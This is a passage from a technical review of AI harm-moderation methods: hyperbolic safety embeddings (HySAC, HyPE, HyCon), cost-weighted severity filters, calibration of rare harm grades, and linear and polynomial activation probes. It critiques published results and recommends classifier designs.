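2. Contrastive losses like CLIP's match safe captions with safe images and unsafe with unsafe, and also match each safe item with its unsafe counterpart in the other medium.
3. Three entailment losses use hyperbolic cones. The safe image should lie in the cone of the safe caption, the unsafe caption in the cone of the safe image, and the unsafe image in the cone of the unsafe caption.

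The entailment losses place safe text nearest the centre, followed by safe images, unsafe text and unsafe images, because anything inside a cone is further from the centre than the cone's tip. A plot of the trained model's distances from the centre has four separate peaks.

HySAC uses this order during search. To find a safe image for an unsafe caption, it moves the caption's vector straight toward the centre until it reaches a radius typical of safe content, then retrieves the nearest image. With a different target radius, the same model retrieves unsafe content, which a moderator might want.

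### Retrieval results

Recall at 1 is the percentage of queries for which the correct item ranks first. When the query is unsafe, the model searches both safe and unsafe items, and only the query's safe counterpart counts as correct. Safe-CLIP, the main baseline, is a flat model made by fine-tuning CLIP on ViSU to move unsafe inputs towards their safe counterparts.

| Model | Safe caption to safe image | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption |
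|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 45.9 | 8.0 | 19.1 |
| Safe-CLIP in hyperbolic space | 46.9 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| HySAC in Euclidean space | 32.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| HySAC without the safe-to-unsafe entailment loss | 51.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
| HySAC | 49.8 | 30.5 | 42.1 |

HySAC performs much better than the other models on unsafe queries and almost as well on safe ones. But curvature alone did not produce the gain, since Safe-CLIP got worse at redirecting unsafe queries when Poppi and colleagues moved it into hyperbolic space. HySAC's advantage also disappears without the loss term that places unsafe captions in the cones of safe images. Every ablation still moves the query, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on that step.

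Poppi and colleagues also tested real unsafe images, using unsafe captions to search a pool of these and 10,000 safe images. HySAC returned safe images for 80% to 96% of the captions, depending on the source, and Safe-CLIP for 83% to 93%. When images were used to search for captions, HySAC returned safe captions 84% to 98% of the time, and Safe-CLIP 66% to 76%. The test doesn't measure relevance, because the real images have no matched safe alternatives, so a model that returned the same safe result for every query would score 100%.

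A flat model has since come close on part of the task. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) redirects each unsafe item to the most similar safe one in the dataset instead of its assigned partner. On ViSU, it scored 27.9 from unsafe caption to safe image and 24.6 from unsafe image to safe caption. These figures aren't strictly comparable with HySAC's, because Safe-CLIP scored 14.5 and 23.8 in the same experiment, well above its scores in the table. Still, they show that a flat space can support much better redirection than the Euclidean version of HySAC achieved.

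### Why the Euclidean version failed

The main evidence that HySAC needs curvature is its comparison with a Euclidean version, which probably trained badly. The Euclidean version scored 32.8 on safe captions, below the original CLIP's 36.8, while every other model in the table that was trained on ViSU scored at least 45.9. Given unsafe images, it ranked the safe caption in its top ten only 0.2% of the time, compared with 32.9% for CLIP and 0.1% for random guessing among the test set's roughly 10,000 captions. If it had only failed to learn the safety order, its scores should have stayed closer to CLIP's.

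Poppi and colleagues reused the hyperbolic model's hyperparameters for the flat model, but a fair comparison needs each model to be tuned separately. The constant K, which sets the width of the cones, is 0.1 in both models but has a different effect in each. In the hyperbolic model, which has a learned curvature −κ, the sine of a cone's half-aperture is 2K / (√κ · r), where r is the length of the vector without the hyperboloid's extra coordinate. Training can therefore widen the hyperbolic cones by lowering κ, an option the flat model lacks.

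The paper doesn't report the final κ, but its rule for moving queries contains a clue. The target radius is

τ = μ + tanh((μ − 0.8)/κ) + 1

where μ is the average distance of the target type from the centre. HySAC's vectors lie roughly 0.5 from the centre. If κ is 0.1, the lowest value that training allowed, τ is 0.505, almost exactly the average. If κ is 1, its starting value, τ is about 1.2, which would send the query far outside the region it is supposed to reach. The rule therefore makes sense only if κ fell to about 0.1, as it did in MERU and similar models.

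If so, HySAC's space is nearly flat where its vectors lie. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* measures how strongly curvature affects a model's embeddings with u = √κ · r, where κ is the strength of the curvature and r is the embeddings' distance from the centre. It finds that distances are distorted by 10% at u ≈ 0.84. None of the seven audited models exceeded 0.37 for images. For HySAC, κ = 0.1 and r = 0.53 give u ≈ 0.17, where a circle around the centre is only 0.5% longer than one of the same radius in a flat plane.

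According to the audit, curvature drops because lowering it widens the cones, which reduces the entailment loss without teaching the model any order. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) cites an experiment from the audit in which removing the entailment loss delayed curvature's fall to the minimum by more than 2,500 training steps. HySAC has three entailment losses.

At κ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the hyperbolic cones have their maximum half-aperture of 90°, while those of the flat version have 11.5°. Cone width also strongly affects scores within the hyperbolic model. When Poppi and colleagues halved its half-apertures, the two unsafe-query scores fell from 30.5 and 42.1 to 7.8 and 4.9. Widening this limit by half lowered them to 4.0 and 6.6, which is also consistent with a half-aperture of 90°, because a wider limit would allow an unsafe item to lie closer to the centre than its safe partner.

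The comparison has two more problems. According to the paper, the flat version used the standard CLIP contrastive loss on vectors of any length, so the two versions may have differed in their measure of similarity as well as their space. The printed formula for the flat cone's angle also swaps the general and the specific item. If the code does the same, the flat model was trained towards the reverse order.

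A fairer flat version would set K to about 0.63, which gives the same cone widths as κ = 0.1. It would also use distance in the contrastive loss and have its own learning rate. With cones of 90°, the entailment loss only requires the unsafe vector to extend at least as far in the safe vector's direction as the safe vector itself does, which is easy to satisfy in flat space.

### What the radius encodes

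HySAC's radius encodes the medium and a yes-or-no safety label that training imposed. It contains no severity grades, and Poppi and colleagues didn't test it for severity. In the toy taxonomy, the entailment loss would be zero once the refund claim and the mass-casualty attack each lay in the cone of their own safe partner, regardless of which of the two was further from the origin.

The order assumes that unsafe content is a special case of safe content. This is plausible for some pairs of captions, since "people in a street" is more general than "people in a street holding rifles". But the losses put the unsafe caption in the cone of the safe *image*, and a photograph of unarmed people doesn't cover armed ones as a special case. Many ViSU pairs aren't related at all. Yousaf and colleagues found one that matches a man stealing from a cash register with a snowboarder in mid-air.

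The radius may also reflect how detailed safe content is. When Poppi and colleagues moved a safe image's vector towards the centre, the captions it retrieved became more general.

HySAC can classify images by applying a threshold to the radius, but the margin is very narrow. In the next table, NudeNet is a set of 1,000 nude images, and the mixed set has 237 safe images and 205 that show nudity, violence or firearms. All figures in the table except the thresholds are percentages.

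| Threshold | NudeNet, missed | Mixed, false positives | Mixed, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.52 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.53 | 10.8 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| 0.54 | 40.4 | 3.6 | 23.1 |
| 0.55 | 40.4 | 2.0 | 38.4 |

The error rates may be higher than they appear. If the last two columns were shares of the safe and the unsafe images, accuracy at a threshold of 0.55 would be 81%, but the paper reports 62.8%. The figures fit better, though not perfectly, as shares of all 442 images. In that case, a threshold of 0.51 flags every safe image, since 53.6% of 442 is 237, the number of safe images, and a threshold of 0.55 misses 83% of the unsafe ones.

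The headline results also use a different threshold for each dataset. HySAC reaches 99.5% accuracy on NudeNet with a threshold of 0.52 and 78.9% on the mixed set with 0.53, beating all five rival classifiers on both. With the thresholds swapped, its accuracy drops to 89.2% on NudeNet, below two rivals, and to 59.7% on the mixed set, below all five. Because a change of 0.01 makes this much difference, the scale has little room for several grades of harm between safe and catastrophic, at least as HySAC was trained.

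### HyPE, a detector built on HySAC's radius

Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, use HySAC's frozen text encoder to screen prompts for image generators and image search. Their detector, HyPE, treats harmful prompts as anomalies. It fits a sphere around the harmless prompts in ViSU, with its centre fixed at the origin, and flags anything outside. The only number it learns is the radius R, which minimises

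½R² + (1/(nν)) Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

where dᵢ is the distance of harmless prompt i from the centre, n is the number of prompts and ν is a constant, here 0.0325. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best R leaves a share νR of the harmless prompts outside. For a radius near 0.5, that is about 1.6%. HyPE is therefore a threshold on HySAC's radius, placed so that roughly one harmless training prompt in 60 raises a false alarm.

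Maljkovic and colleagues compared it with five existing detectors:

| Prompts | Measure | HyPE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | F1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| MMA | F1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | F1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| I2P subset, all harmful | Share detected | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| NSFW56K, all harmful | Share detected | 0.99 | 0.95 |

HyPE did at least as well as every other detector tested on these sets, which is impressive for a detector with one trained parameter. But its large lead is on ViSU, the dataset its encoder was trained on. It also classified 99% of harmless captions from the COCO dataset as safe, but ViSU's safe captions come from COCO too, so this is weak evidence about harmless prompts in general.

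HyPE is less reliable against rewording. A paraphrasing attack on ViSU prompts, run at the milder of two strengths, reduced HyPE's recall from 0.98 to 0.67. Maljkovic and colleagues also gave an attacker full access to the encoder and the radius. Recall fell from 0.99 to 0.12 as the attack put more weight on staying inside the sphere. They argue that the prompts had lost most of their harmful content by then, and their printed examples do read like strings of random words.

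To justify hyperbolic space, the HyPE paper also fits the same kind of detector to ordinary CLIP embeddings. It reports a precision of 0.08, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66 for that detector, but that precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.15, so at least one figure is wrong. A precision of 0.50 would fit the other two figures, and would mean that the CLIP detector flagged nearly everything in a balanced test set. Whichever figure is wrong, the comparison changes both the geometry and the encoder's training data. HyPE's sphere is fitted only to harmless prompts, but the HySAC encoder it uses had already been trained on the unsafe half of ViSU, and CLIP's had not. The right control is a Euclidean encoder trained on the same pairs to separate safe from unsafe content.

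An earlier flat system suggests that such a control could do well. *Latent Guard* (2024), which is unrelated to the detector of the same name by Zhao and colleagues, is trained on top of CLIP's text encoder to recognise unsafe concepts. Safe and unsafe prompts are mixed in CLIP's own space, but this training separates them into distinct regions.

The cluster scores for HySAC are modest. Maljkovic and colleagues computed the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. HySAC scored 0.08, CLIP 0.02 and Safe-CLIP 0.01. Among each prompt's five nearest neighbours, 91% had the same safety label in HySAC, compared with 78% in CLIP. (Safe-CLIP's 60% is no failure, since its training deliberately merges unsafe prompts with safe ones.)

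HyPE can reach an F1 of 0.98 despite a silhouette score of 0.08 because it uses only the radius. The silhouette score uses the full distance between prompts, most of which presumably reflects their topic. HySAC has in effect added one coordinate for safety to a space still organised mainly by topic, and a flat space can have such a coordinate too.

### Steering image generators

Briglia, Facchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Latent Spaces Are Flat*, use hyperbolic embeddings to change what an image generator produces. Their method, HyCon, uses HyCoCLIP's text encoder to embed prompts with and without an unwanted concept, such as nudity. It averages the embeddings in each group and takes the direction from one average to the other. A direction in hyperbolic space is tied to its starting point, so HyCon uses parallel transport to carry the direction to each new prompt's embedding, then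 moves the embedding along it. A small adapter passes the result to the generator.

Briglia and colleagues report the best results to date on four safety benchmarks with four generators. They also report smoother changes than with flat steering as the steering strength increases. But HyCoCLIP is one of the nearly flat models in the audit, and where curvature is that weak, parallel transport is almost the same as adding one fixed vector to every prompt. The improvement may therefore come from HyCoCLIP's training or from the adapter. Keeping both and replacing only the hyperbolic steps with straight-line ones would show whether the hyperbolic steps contribute.

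HyCon gives users graded control over how much of a concept appears in a picture by letting them choose how far to move the prompt. But more nudity or blood is not the same as a worse harm.

### A test for graded severity

Without any new training, researchers could embed texts that people have graded for severity and check whether HySAC's radius rises with the grade. They should use only unsafe texts, compare them within one category at a time and control for length. Graded data exists, but the grades often go unused. For example, *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) introduces a Lithuanian corpus with severity annotations, then reduces them to hate or no hate for its experiments. HySAC would need English translations of these texts. A strong correlation between radius and severity would be surprising, because HySAC's training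 losses don't reward any order among unsafe texts.

The larger experiment would train a model on severity. It needs families of captions that share a scene:

| Caption | Grade |
|---|---|
| A man stands beside a parked car | 0 |
| A man with a folded umbrella stands beside a parked car | 0 |
| A man scratches the paint of a parked car | 1 |
| A man smashes the windows of a parked car | 2 |
| A man sets fire to a parked car with the driver inside | 4 |

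The umbrella caption adds detail without adding harm, so it separates severity from specificity. Whenever two captions in a family have different severity grades, the loss for that pair would be max(0, m − (s_graver − s_milder)), where s is the model's severity score and m is a margin.

Three models should learn from the same data, with the same encoder and cone width. Each should be tuned separately and trained with several random seeds. The first uses the radius in hyperbolic space as its score, the second uses the radius in flat space, and the third uses a separate flat coordinate and leaves the radius free. If the radius also has to represent how specific a caption is, the umbrella should increase the radius in the first two models but not affect the score in the third.

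Leaving out a grade during training would show whether the models learn a scale or just a set of labels. Models that learn a scale should place the smashed windows between the scratched paint and the fire even when trained without grade 2. The test should also hold out whole categories.

Moving queries as HySAC does can also test whthe model has learned all four levels of severity. Starting from the fire, a short move down the severity scale should retrieve the smashed windows, and a longer one the scratched paint. If the results jump straight from the fire to the man standing by his car, the model has learned only two levels.

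Better results from the hyperbolic model would count as evidence for curvature only if its vectors lay far enough from the origin for curvature to matter, with u around 0.84 or more. The researchers would probably have to fix the curvature before training, which would otherwise likely flatten the space again.

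## What this means for building classifiers and probes

A moderation filter has to turn scores into decisions, and some of its mistakes are far more serious than others. A single harm score with a single threshold doesn't account for this difference.

### Weighing errors by cost

Suppose the penalty for missing a harm of grade 1, 2, 3 or 4 is 1, 5, 50 or 1,000, respectively, and the penalty for blocking a harmless message is 2. Message A has a 90% chance of being a grade 1 harm and a 10% chance of being harmless. Message B has a 2% chance of being a grade 4 harm and a 98% chance of being harmless.

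| Message | Harm score | Expected cost of passing | Expected cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.02 | 20 | 1.96 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks A and passes B, although passing B has by far the higher expected loss. Blocking both would minimise expected loss. If flagged messages go to a human reviewer instead, at a fixed loss of 2 each, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to pass A and review B, the reverse of what the threshold does.

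Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would catch B, but it would also block message C, which has a 2% chance of being a grade 1 harm. The expected loss is 1.96 from blocking C and 0.02 from passing it. No threshold can separate B from C because they have the same harm score.

A filter that minimises cost needs a probability for each grade. It blocks a message if

p₁ + 5p₂ + 50p₃ + 1,000p₄ > 2p₀

where p₀ is the probability that the message is harmless. If a message can only be harmless or of one particular grade, blocking pays above a probability of 67% for grade 1, 29% for grade 2, 3.8% for grade 3 and 0.2% for grade 4.

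The penalties above are invented, but applying them to real detection rates shows how much they matter. Yin and colleagues measured how many responses several moderators flagged at each severity level. The last column of the table applies the penalties to the misses, assuming equal numbers of responses at each level.

| Moderator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Overall | Average cost of misses |
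|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard-8B | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.5% | 18.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 75.5% | 15.6 |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 65.2% | 44.1 |

GPT-4o flags more responses overall than ShieldGemma, but its misses are more serious. The second result depends on a difference of one percentage point at level 4, which is only a handful of responses.

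A moderation model's confidence that a response is unsafe doesn't reliably indicate how severe the harm is. Yin and colleagues found that LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard gave harmful responses an average "unsafe" probability above 0.9 at every severity level. When they compared responses to the same query, the order of the probabilities didn't match the order of severity for 56 to 80 of 279 queries, depending on the moderator.

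Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, uses a simpler cost formula that gives all harms the same weight:

R = (1 − π)·FA + π·λ·Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. Hu tested moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. If 5% of messages are harmful and both errors count equally, R is 0.12 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo is the better choice even though it misses 54% of harmful items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, R is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen, so Qwen is better.

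### Five designs

A classifier must produce outputs that can be used in cost-weighted decisions. The designs below differ in the labels they need and in how they fail when the same severity grade means different things in different harm categories.

| Design | Labels needed | Failure when grades aren't comparable |
|---|---|---|
| One binary probe | Harmful or harmless | Ranks harms by how recognisable they are |
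| One probe per category | Harmful and similar harmless texts for each category | Scores from different probes have no common scale |
| One ordinal head | A severity grade for each text | Treats level 4 profanity and level 4 weapons advice as equally bad |
| Separate heads for category and severity | A category and a grade for each text | Same as the ordinal head, unless grades depend on the category |
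| Taxonomy-aware loss | A category for each text, and the tree | Ignores severity, whether or not grades are comparable |

**One probe per category** lets a developer set a stricter threshold for weapons than for profanity. The main drawback is the data this requires. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that extending its probes to other harms, such as biological weapons, will take training data, clear policies and evaluations specific to each category. A fine taxonomy needs a lot of data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose developers generated data for 2,940 subcategories, with a harmless counterpart for every harmful one. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, but only around 430 per subcategory, spread over 46 languages.

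False alarms also add up. If 55 probes each flag 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, together they flag 42%.

**An ordinal head** uses one direction for all grades, so the many mild examples help estimate the direction used to grade the few severe ones. If each category has its own rubric, the head can have separate cut points for each category. But the scores still can't be used to rank fraud against violence, because adding 10 to the score of every fraud text and to every fraud cut point would leave every predicted grade unchanged.

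**Separate heads** for category and severity can share one encoder. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes a similar version of the guard model Qwen3Guard, with one head for the safety label and another for the harm category. Combining the heads' outputs can introduce errors. Suppose a message is equally likely to be a grade 1 fraud or a grade 4 threat of violence. Each head correctly gives 50/50, but multiplying their outputs gives a 25% chance of grade 4 fraud, which is impossible here. If the loss from missing a harm is 100 for a grade 4 fraud, 1,000 for a grade 4 threat and 1 for any grade 1 harm, the multiplied outputs give an expected loss of 275.5, when the true figure is 500.5. A severity head that predicts separate grade probabilities for each category avoids this error.

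**A taxonomy-aware loss** penalises a wrong category by its distance from the right one in the tree. This is useful if the category determines which team reviews a message, because a near miss reaches a team with related expertise. It is a poor substitute for a loss based on severity. In the toy taxonomy, mistaking the mass-casualty attack for a threatening message is a two-step error that lowers the grade from 4 to 2. Mistaking the pension theft for a threatening message is a four-step error that lowers the grade only from 3 to 2, so the loss penalises the less dangerous mistake more.

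A sensible default is a category head, a severity head that depends on the category, and a table that sets a penalty for each combination of category and grade. BingoGuard's 11 topics and four harmful levels would need 44 penalties. Setting them requires moral comparisons between categories, which separate rubrics avoid, but the policy's owners would make those comparisons openly instead of leaving them to the training data. This recommendation rests on reasoning, because none of the work described here compares all five designs.

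Some experimental evidence supports training a model on severity grading and harm detection together. When Yin and colleagues trained a model only to grade severity, its macro F1 was 69.3. Training it to detect harmful queries and responses as well raised this to 78.4. But the joint model was also trained on about 52,000 more examples, so the gain may come from the extra data.

### Guard models with more than two grades

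The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents its three tiers, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", as severity levels, but defines content as controversial when its harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. The developers trained one model that leaned towards "safe" and another that leaned towards "unsafe", then labelled an example controversial when the two disagreed. The middle tier therefore marks ambiguity, so an ambiguous request for help with a massacre could be labelled controversial, while an unmistakable but minor insult could be labelled unsafe.

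The controversial tier lets operators adjust strictness by treating controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). For the 8-billion-parameter model, switching from strict to loose raised F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9 to 82.8 but lowered it on the Aegis benchmark from 91.4 to 76.0. The report's average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard.

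Other systems grade severity more directly. Yin and colleagues based their rubrics partly on the guidelines of Microsoft's Azure moderation service, which returns a severity level for each of several harm categories. *FlexGuard* gives each message a risk score from 0 to 100, and operators choose the threshold. Its benchmark has five severity tiers and three policies. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate one also allows low-severity content, and the loose one allows everything below high severity.

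On prompts, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, even with a threshold tuned for each. Much of that drop could occur without any change in error rates, though *FlexGuard* takes it as a sign that binary moderators adapt badly. F1 also falls when unsafe items become rarer, and they make up half of the benchmark under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. With those proportions, a detector that catches 83% of unsafe prompts and flags 17% of safe ones scores 83 under the strict policy and 71 under the loose one.

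Comparing models under the same policy avoids this problem. Under the strict policy, FlexGuard scored 84.0, about the same as Qwen3Guard. Under the loose policy, it scored 78.3, 11 points higher than Qwen3Guard. Graded training therefore seems to help most when the filter has to tell moderate from severe harm. However, FlexGuard has an advantage on this benchmark because its training scores and the benchmark's labels follow the same kind of rubric.

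An ablation provides better evidence that the grades themselves help. The model had an average F1 of 64.3 on prompts when trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Training it to output a continuous score derived from those same labels raised F1 only to 64.6, so a continuous output is not enough without graded labels. Training it on severity scores from a language model, adjusted to agree with the binary labels, raised F1 to 77.9.

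### Calibrating rare grades

Cost-weighted decisions need calibrated probabilities. If a classifier is calibrated, about 20% of the messages to which it assigns a 20% chance of harm are harmful. Hu found that all six general-purpose models tested were overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds by a constant T, fitted on held-out data. With T = 4, a probability of 99% becomes 76%. The best values of T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and scaling reduced the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

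Temperature scaling doesn't change how messages are ranked or any decision made at a 50% threshold, but it can change decisions that weigh errors by the harm they do. With T = 4, a 0.1% chance of a grade 4 harm becomes 15%, far above the 0.2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. If a developer fits T mostly to common, mild cases, it may be wrong for rare, severe ones.

An average calibration error can hide such problems. Llama-3.1-8B had an error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. Rare grades are even easier to overlook. If one message in a thousand is grade 4, a classifier that always gives grade 4 a probability of zero has a calibration error of only 0.001 for that grade. Strong classifiers can also be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard separated safe from unsafe content well but made many mistakes with over 90% confidence.

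Developers often add extra severe examples to the training data, which makes the predicted probabilities too high for real traffic. Suppose grade 4 makes up 25% of the training data but 0.1% of traffic. If grade 4 texts and all other texts otherwise look the same in both, the correction is to multiply the odds by

(0.001/0.999) / (0.25/0.75) ≈ 0.003

A predicted probability of 50% then becomes 0.3%. That is still enough to justify blocking under the costs above.

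Measuring errors on the rarest grade takes many examples. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a filter misses fewer than 1% of grade 4 harms. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in n examples would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. The developer therefore needs 299 grade 4 examples without a single miss, or 473 with one. Estimating a miss rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes

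1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,520 examples.

If one message in a thousand is grade 4, finding 299 of them by random sampling requires labelling about 299,000 messages. The *FlexGuard* annotators labelled about 25 items an hour from scratch and 90 when a language model drafted the labels. At those rates, labelling would take about 12,000 hours from scratch or 3,300 with drafted labels. Writing the severe examples by hand is much less work, but the measured miss rate then applies only to harms phrased the way the writers phrased them.

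Sampling only messages with high harm scores also saves labour, but it misses any severe harms that the filter scored low. Labellers therefore also need to label some of the messages that the filter passed.

### Spending more computation on unclear cases

Most messages are harmless, and a probe that needs little computation can clear most of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It used less than a fortieth of the computation needed to run a larger classifier on every exchange.

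A flag from the first stage only triggers some extra computation, so that stage's threshold can be low enough to catch messages like B. *Constitutional Classifiers++* covers a single family of very severe harms, so the system doesn't have to compare severity across unrelated categories.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build a cascade into a single probe. They average a prompt's activations into one vector z and compute

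s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The others capture interactions between activation entries. Products can solve problems that a linear probe can't, such as the earlier example with four harms at the corners of a square. If x and y are the coordinates, the score 1 + 2x + 3y − 4xy gives all four grades exactly.

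Training fits the linear part first, freezes it, then adds one power at a time. In use, the probe computes the terms in the same order and stops once the probability of harm is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. Stopping early often matches the performance of the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

On the WildGuardMix test set, the full polynomial beat the linear probe by only 0.04 to 1.35 F1 points across four models. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on validation data, so the change in data affected performance far more than the choice between a linear and a polynomial probe.

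The stopping rule also has the same weakness as a single threshold. With τ = 0.1, message B exits early as clearly harmless because its harm score is 0.02. Hu tested sending the least confident items to human reviewers, which would miss B for the same reason. A severity filter should keep evaluating a message while the expected costs of passing and blocking it are close, or while the chance of a grade 4 harm is above its limit. This advice is inferred rather than tested, because Oldfield and colleagues tested only harmful against harmless prompts.

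### Combining layers and tokens

Combining layers seems to help more than adding powers. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared probes on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its probe scores the last prompt token at every layer, summarises how those scores change across layers in 39 numbers and feeds them into a logistic regression. The average AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the probe caught 64% of unsafe prompts, compared with 56% for the single-layer probe. Feeding one linear score per layer into a logistic regression did almost as well, so this simpler version is a good starting point.

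Sim and Park also trained on six benchmarks and tested on a seventh. On the three hardest test benchmarks, comparing each activation with the average safe and average unsafe activation worked best. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 29.1% for the full 39-number probe. Optimised boundaries separated the training data more sharply, but much less of that separation carried over to the test benchmarks. If future messages will differ from the training data, class averages are worth testing alongside other methods.

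In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) select informative activation entries from every layer and pass them to a small neural network. Across seven benchmarks, the network's average macro F1 was 85.6 to 86.7 on four base models, while guard models built from the same base models scored 70.7 to 83.4. The network has about 250 times fewer trainable parameters than the guard models. But they trained it on the training portions of the same benchmarks, so it could learn each benchmark's labelling policy. It also beat the guard models on a benchmark of reasoning traces that it hadn't been trained on.

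Combining evidence across tokens reduces false positives from single alarming words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averages a probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. It also penalises uneven scores in harmless training conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmful conversations caught rose by 35.55% relative to a strong baseline. The gains were much smaller on a general dataset whose texts were about a tenth as long. Averaging needs particular care in a severity filter, because it would dilute a grave request that takes up one sentence of a long, otherwise harmless conversation.

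### Which probe to try first

A linear probe with one score per layer is the best first choice for detecting harm. It takes little compute, performed well across nine models, and provides a baseline for anything more complex. A small nonlinear probe is worth adding if it still improves results on whole datasets held out from training. The experiments supporting this order used yes-or-no labels, so extending it to severity is an inference. A severity probe also has to pass the controls for vocabulary, topic and refusal described earlier.

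A hyperbolic head is worth trying when three conditions hold:

- **The embedding must be small.** In the WordNet experiments, the hyperbolic advantage was gone by 50 dimensions. A small embedding can be worth having for a very large search index: a billion items take 40 gigabytes with ten 4-byte numbers each, and 400 gigabytes with a hundred.
- **The taxonomy is deep.** Most harm taxonomies are too shallow to meet this condition.
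- **The task is retrieval by level.** An analyst might start from one scam and want the broader category first, then fraud in general. Moving a query towards the centre, as HySAC does, suits this task, although it may not need curvature.

Even then, the developer should compare it with an equally well-tuned flat head. Severity should have its own output in both versions, because HySAC's radius threshold was already very sensitive when it had only two classes to separate.
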